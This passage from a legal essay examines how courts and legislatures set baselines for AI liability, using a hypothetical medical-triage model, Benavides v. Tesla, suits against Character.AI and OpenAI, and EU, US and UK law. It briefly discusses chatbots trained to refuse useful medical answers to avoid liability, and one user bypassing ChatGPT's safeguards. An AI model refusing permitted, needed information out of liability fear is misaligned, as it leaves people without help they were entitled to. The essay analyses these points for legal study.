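Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability may make a product less useful even if companies keep selling it. A developer that must pay whenever someone misuses information about medicine doses will train its chatbot to avoid the subject, even with people who need the answer. The triage company could likewise cut its misses by flagging nearly everyone as urgent. The economist Steven Shavell has argued that governments should deal with such losses by subsidizing activities that benefit the public. That could work for a triage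 model, where $7.2 million would close the gap. But Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave a chatbot developer with the same reason to refuse any particular risky question. The subsidy would have to reward specific useful answers, and it is hard to imagine a government administering that well.

Strict liability does not entirely remove the human baseline either, because the patient still has to prove causation. Suppose version 1 misses a heart attack that a clinician would also have missed. If the court asks what would have happened had the model flagged her message, she wins by showing that prompt treatment would have helped. If the court asks what would have happened had the hospital never bought the model, she loses because the clinician would have missed the heart attack too. The first question is more natural in a lawsuit about a miss, but a legislature adopting this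 rule would be wise to specify that courts should ask it.

Ramakrishnan thinks that scholars who would replace negligence with strict liability, or with a hybrid such as products liability, significantly outnumber those who defend negligence. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) describes "a growing chorus" in favor of strict liability for all AI harms, but calls the idea a "siren song", tempting mainly because neural networks are so hard to inspect. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey would use negligence, products liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on the application and the type of harm. That seems sensible, because the triage result depends so much on the rule for clinicians.

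### Letting the safety record choose the rule

To address the unequal treatment of people and machines, Abbott (2018) proposes in *The Reasonable Computer* that a supplier be liable only for negligence if it can show that its autonomous computer is safer than a reasonable person. The court would judge what the computer did, not how the company designed it, by asking whether a reasonable person would have done the same.

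This conflicts with Lemann, since the model's overall record would decide which rule applied. But the triage company would still pay for misses that a competent clinician would have avoided. Those could be almost none of the model's misses or almost all of them, depending on how far its mistakes overlap with those of clinicians. The label "negligence" is also a little misleading, because the company could take every precaution and still have to pay for the model's mistake, much as an employer pays for an employee's. For this reason, Ramakrishnan regards such proposals as strict liability in disguise.

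In Abbott's more radical second step, courts would judge people by what a computer would have done, once computers are safer than people and practical to use in their place. A clinician's best efforts would no longer be enough to avoid liability, so hospitals would owe money for many more of the 200 misses. That would remove much of the financial advantage of keeping clinicians. Eventually courts would judge computers against other computers too, which would raise all the difficulties of using the best rival as a baseline.

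Comparisons like these get harder as AI spreads. Ramakrishnan imagines a diagnostic model that nearly every competent doctor uses. The profession's error rate would then mostly reflect the model's errors, so the model couldn't do worse than the profession. There may be no human job to compare with a general-purpose assistant that accidentally burns down a house. Comparing the assistant with other AI systems would require choosing which ones, and they differ in architecture, computing power and the software around them. These difficulties are serious for Abbott's proposal, but much less so for a court that only has to compare a system with the same system plus a check.

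Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, has suggested that a manufacturer of self-driving cars should satisfy its duty to program them safely if testing before sale shows that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. Courts could apply this standard without understanding the software, and companies would know in advance what they had to achieve. But Casey calls a blanket safe harbor of this sort "fatally flawed". Version 1 is exactly twice as safe as clinicians, so under a similar rule the company could leave out the check, and 10 patients a year would suffer harm that was cheap to prevent.

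Raising the threshold doesn't solve this. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* reports that in June 2026 the advocacy group Families for Safe Streets proposed that automated vehicles should be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average before full commercial deployment, and never worse in any operating environment. Version 2 of the triage model, with 8 misses, is only five times as safe as clinicians, so a tenfold requirement would keep it out of hospitals and leave patients with the clinicians' 40 misses. The requirement for each operating environment is more useful, because an average can hide a group that the product serves badly. A similar requirement for each group of patients could expose version 1's failures with those who don't write in English.

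### What users expect

The consumer expectations test could help patients who can't afford to investigate a model, because it doesn't require proof of an alternative design. But it makes the baseline depend on what people believe about AI.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, thinks the test could keep courts from inadvertently imposing liability for every failure. The 1998 *Restatement* treats a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. That works for an airbag, which the maker designs to open under specified conditions. If it meets the specification and a passenger still gets hurt, it hasn't malfunctioned. But developers often give AI safety measures a goal, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every crash or harmful output then counts as a malfunction, however careful the developer was. Geistfeld calls this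 liability a "perfection tax". For the triage company, whose goal is to flag every urgent case, the tax would come to $9 million a year even with the check.

He would return to the previous *Restatement*'s version of the test and ask whether the product performed more dangerously than consumers expected after an adequate warning. If the triage company told its customers that the model misses 20 cases in 10,000, a single miss would not prove a malfunction.

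Because the company writes the warning, it could protect itself with a gloomy disclaimer that nobody reads. Courts could limit this by accepting only specific, accurate figures, which would at least encourage companies to measure their error rates. If the company also advertises that the model "never misses a heart attack", that should raise the standard. But even an accurate warning doesn't improve a bad product. Leaving out the $200,000 check would still be unreasonable after the company had disclosed the consequences, so courts would need the risk-utility test as well.

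The patient may also never see the warning, since the hospital is the customer. Ramakrishnan describes a 1998 case in which a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against a fertilizer maker after someone turned its product into a weapon. The victims couldn't show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. A court that considered only the hospital's expectations could treat patients the same way. It would be fairer to ask what safety the people exposed to the product are entitled to expect.

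### Catastrophic harm

The case for strict liability changes when a failure could kill thousands of people. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI (the most capable models) to blasting or keeping a tiger. The law already makes people pay for harm from such "abnormally dangerous" activities even if they took reasonable precautions. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) takes the same approach in a model bill.

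Weil's argument, as Ramakrishnan reports it, is that a negligence claim depends on identifying a precaution the developer failed to take, but models may behave dangerously in ways that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent. If no precaution was available, there is nothing to compare the developer's conduct with. Ramakrishnan answers that a court can find the decision to release the model negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. The court then compares releasing the product with not releasing it. Version 1 would pass this test easily, because without it patients would depend on clinicians who miss twice as many cases. Releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might be negligent.

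Ramakrishnan also doubts that strict liability would make developers careful about the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. In one of the article's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a disaster costing $200 billion. A basic safety program costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of disaster. An advanced program costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% chance, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1% chance. When expected harm is included, the comprehensive program is the best for society, with a total cost of $400 million compared with $2.01 billion for the basic one.

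The developer's calculation is different because it can lose at most $5 billion. Under strict liability, the basic program costs it $60 million, including the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing everything. The advanced program costs $75 million and the comprehensive one $205 million, so the developer chooses the basic program. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives, since a careful developer can escape liability. That is true if a court would accept the advanced program as careful enough, because the developer would then pay $50 million for that program and avoid the $60 million cost of the basic one. But immunity would not make the comprehensive program worthwhile for the developer, because it costs $190 million more than the basic program and would save at most $50 million in expected losses.

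Weil offers a partial answer in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), where he discusses changing tort law so that people could sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. Such lawsuits could reach a developer while it still had the money to pay, but only after a smaller disaster had happened. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is not enough and that governments, or independent experts with real authority, need to check developers' precautions in advance. Given these numbers, that conclusion is hard to avoid whichever liability rule the courts adopt.

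## How courts and legislators have set the baseline

### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025 a Miami jury returned the first verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Autopilot can steer the car and control its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot would have kept the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and going 62. He dropped his phone, bent down to find it and ran a stop sign at a T-junction. His car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and pushed it into Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was badly injured. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for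 Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but neither braked nor gave an audible warning.

In that order, Judge Beth Bloom let the jury consider three alleged design defects, two of which became the center of the case.

One was that Autopilot worked on unsuitable roads. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but they could turn it on along two-lane county roads like this one. Alan Moore, an engineer testifying for the plaintiffs, pointed out that the car's GPS could already identify the class of road. By 2019 at least two other manufacturers were confining their systems to suitable roads, a practice known as geofencing. Tesla replied that those systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel and so needed stricter limits.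 Bloom left the jury to decide how much that difference mattered.

The other main theory was that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. It detected drivers' hands by sensing force on the steering wheel. After three warnings it shut off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a "strikeout", but a driver could restore it by shifting into park and then into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, and on average he restarted Autopilot within two and a half minutes. When he crashed, he had already had one strikeout that day and was one warning away from another.

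Moore thought a strikeout should disable Autopilot for a week. Tesla objected that a longer suspension would have changed the timing of McGee's later strikeouts, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that day. Bloom found this persuasive but held that an expert doesn't need certainty. She added that Tesla had since adopted such a policy, which undermined its claim that there was no evidence the policy would change drivers' behavior.

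The third theory was that the car should have braked or sounded a warning once it detected the obstacles. Moore couldn't name another car that would have done so. In Florida that doesn't defeat a claim, because plaintiffs can rely on the consumer expectations test. But Tesla could still use evidence about other cars in its defense. Its expert ran track tests meant to show that no manufacturer's system could have prevented this kind of crash in 2019. Bloom excluded the daylight tests, in which cars approached the back of a target at 25 miles per hour, because they were too unlike the crash. She admitted night tests in which cars approached the side of a target at about 60 miles per hour.

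The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It awarded more than $42 million against Tesla in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal reported. Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

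### How far the verdict supports Lemann

All three theories concern particular choices by Tesla, and a jury could accept any of them without knowing how many crashes Autopilot causes or prevents in total. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told CBT News that the crash was "not an indictment of autonomous vehicles as a whole". Lemann's 2019 article defends this kind of lawsuit.

But the jury also heard about Autopilot's overall safety. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had claimed since 2016 that cars on Autopilot were safer than human drivers, and Tesla published figures that it said proved this. In Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026), Lemann writes that the question was "hotly disputed at trial". The jurors may have thought Autopilot's record was irrelevant, or they may not have believed Tesla's account of it, and nobody outside the jury room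 can tell which. The verdict is evidence for Lemann's rule only if they thought the record was irrelevant.

Because the plaintiffs sought punitive damages, they had their own reason to bring up Tesla's boasts. Musk's statements counted against the company if they led drivers to trust Autopilot too much, whether or not the statistics were right. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that admitting those statements and evidence of other crashes was unfair enough to require a new trial. The judges in the all-terrain vehicle cases also allowed broad safety comparisons when punitive damages were at stake, though in those cases the manufacturer wanted them.

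Causation also required a human baseline, because McGee would have been steering the car himself if Autopilot had been blocked on that road. Moore conceded that people without Autopilot also run that stop sign, and that McGee might have been distracted by his phone anyway. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other main expert, agreed that it would be speculative to say he would have left the phone alone. The plaintiffs answered that Autopilot had made him complacent, and that a driver who has to steer must look up more often.

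That answer depends on how people drive on such roads with and without Autopilot. If Tesla had good data showing that Autopilot prevented crashes on two-lane county roads, turning it off there would be unlikely to make the design safer. A court following Lemann could admit such data because they concern the proposed change rather than Autopilot's overall record.

Lemann's comments on the case mostly concern how to divide responsibility between drivers and manufacturers. Before the trial, in Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary* (2025), Lemann described the ultimate question as how far companies must go to make their products foolproof. Afterward, in Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), Lemann called the result "a major vindication" of the plaintiffs' theory but warned that it might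 not survive an appeal. The victims' status as bystanders also helped the plaintiffs. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, and in most states a driver who was 67% responsible would recover nothing.

In June 2026 a Tesla reportedly using a newer driver-assistance system ran off a residential street in Katy, Texas, and killed Martha Avila inside her house. The driver had pressed the accelerator to the floor, and prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. In Marquette Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash*, Lemann welcomed the prosecution but asked how far manufacturers should also have to design for "foreseeable misuse". He still considered it an open question whether automation or negligent driving causes such deaths. Lemann does not mention the scope problem in any of these posts, though he was planning to spend part of that summer writing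 an article about *Benavides*.

### The argument over 2019 technology

The appeal could settle what "state of the art" means in Florida. A state statute requires courts to judge a design by the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when the manufacturer made the product, not when the injury happened. Four business groups rely on this rule in a brief supporting Tesla, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that geofencing, driver-monitoring cameras and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane were not customary in 2019, so ordinary buyers would not have expected them. They add that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for things that aren't there and cause a rear-end collision. In their view, the verdict punishes Tesla for selling one safety feature without adding several more, and will discourage companies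 from introducing such features at all.

This argument is good for braking, because nobody identified a 2019 car that would have stopped, but much weaker for geofencing. The statute refers to knowledge, not custom, and Tesla's car already had the location data it needed. If industry custom were the limit, a company could ignore, without liability, any precaution that only its most careful competitors had taken. FCA could have made the same argument in *Varela* if few other carmakers had fitted automatic brakes.

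Tesla also argues that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages against it. The cap would reduce the $200 million punitive award to about $127 million without affecting the finding that Autopilot was defective.

### Chatbots as products

A court has to decide whether a chatbot is a product before it can ask whether the chatbot has a design defect. Products liability traditionally covers physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to apply it to ideas. For example, readers who follow bad advice in a book usually can't sue the publisher for selling a defective product.

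In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on the app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. Among other design flaws, Garcia alleged that the app failed to check users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content.

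This distinction narrows the baseline from the start. Garcia could compare the app with the same app plus an age check, and she didn't have to show that chatbots do teenagers more harm than good. But Conway ruled only on whether the claims could go forward. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a California state court that August over his conversations with ChatGPT. Their claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They argue that ChatGPT should have refused to discuss methods of suicide and ended such conversations. As evidence that this was feasible, they point out that OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT to refuse requests for copyrighted material.

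The parents later compared OpenAI's conduct with its own past practice. They allege that its guidelines once required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that in 2024 the company replaced this rule with one that kept the conversation going. An earlier version is often a weak baseline, but this one could be strong because, if the parents are right, OpenAI was already using the safer rule and can't easily say it was impractical. OpenAI could still argue that the change helped other users, since people in distress may feel abandoned when a chatbot refuses to talk. To assess that argument, a jury would need evidence about conversations about self-harm, not about ChatGPT's overall usefulness.

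OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that Raine had bypassed its safeguards and broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Tesla made a similar defense in *Benavides*, and plaintiffs can answer both by arguing that a company should expect some misuse and design for it. Teenagers ignoring a chatbot's terms of use is at least as foreseeable as drivers looking at their phones.

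### Baselines in legislation

The European Union's new product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Liability is strict but requires a defect.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable uses, the needs of the intended users and any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. A product isn't defective merely because a better product, or a better version of the same one, is already on the market or arrives later.

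This is close to Lemann's point about older cars, but "merely" matters as much here as "simply" does in Lemann's article. A better version doesn't prove a defect by itself, but it can help show what safety people were entitled to expect. The directive has no matching rule for the company's side. Article 7 doesn't excuse a product because it is safer overall than the alternatives, though it doesn't stop a court from considering that among the circumstances.

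Article 11 gives manufacturers several defenses. One applies if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect, either when the product was released or while the manufacturer still controlled it. This is narrower than the usual American idea of the state of the art, because it concerns whether anyone could have found the defect, not whether anyone could have fixed it cheaply. Member states may choose not to offer this defense.

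Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist at release. They lose that defense if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, and the matter was within their control. A manufacturer that can still send updates generally counts as in control.

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law. It would let people sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or selling it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. Most plaintiffs who claim defective design would have to show a reasonable alternative design, which the 1998 *Restatement* also requires but the EU directive does not.

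The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a human baseline. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles, which is a test of aggregate safety.

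However, these standards help officials decide which vehicles to allow on the road, and they don't determine damages. Compensation comes mainly under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove a defect, so courts don't need a baseline unless the insurer sues. The government can therefore consider total deaths when it authorizes a vehicle, without an injured person losing her claim because of the vehicle's good record.

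American courts may eventually get more guidance from the American Law Institute, which in 2024 began a project on civil liability for AI. The project's reporter, or lead drafter, Mark Geistfeld, favors a version of the consumer expectations test. The Institute's principles don't bind courts, and its members can reject a reporter's views, but its earlier work on product design has been very influential.

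### The triage model under the EU directive and the AI LEAD Act

Suppose the triage company releases version 1 in an EU country in January 2027. The six patients who didn't write in English would have a good claim. Hospitals serve people who speak many languages, so this use was foreseeable. The state-of-knowledge defense would not help the company, because it could have discovered the weakness by testing the model on messages in other languages. Under the AI LEAD Act, the same patients could propose sending their messages to a nurse as the reasonable alternative design.

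The other 14 patients would probably do better in Europe. They wouldn't have to identify a specific change, and a court would consider what safety the public is entitled to expect, not just what the hospital expected when it bought the model. Article 7 also requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. A smoke alarm that doesn't sound during a fire is an obvious example, and a triage model that misses a heart attack is arguably another.

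If courts apply that factor strictly, every miss could become a defect, a result Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax". The company would answer that no triage system catches everyone and that clinicians miss twice as many cases. The directive lets a court consider this, so aggregate safety could influence what people are entitled to expect, though it isn't a defense. Lemann's rule would exclude aggregate safety. Under the American bill, the 14 would have to show a workable alternative that would have caught their cases or persuade a court that version 1 was unreasonably dangerous on some other ground.

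Neither the rival's 12 misses nor version 2's 8 would be enough to prove a defect under the directive. A patient whom version 1 misses in August, a month after version 2 came out, is a harder case. If version 2 improved on a model that was already safe enough, the company owes her nothing for being slow to install it. If version 1 had fallen below the safety that people were entitled to expect, and the company could have updated it, the company can't defend itself by saying that the model was acceptable in January. The result would change if the hospital had refused the update, because installing it would then be outside the company's control.
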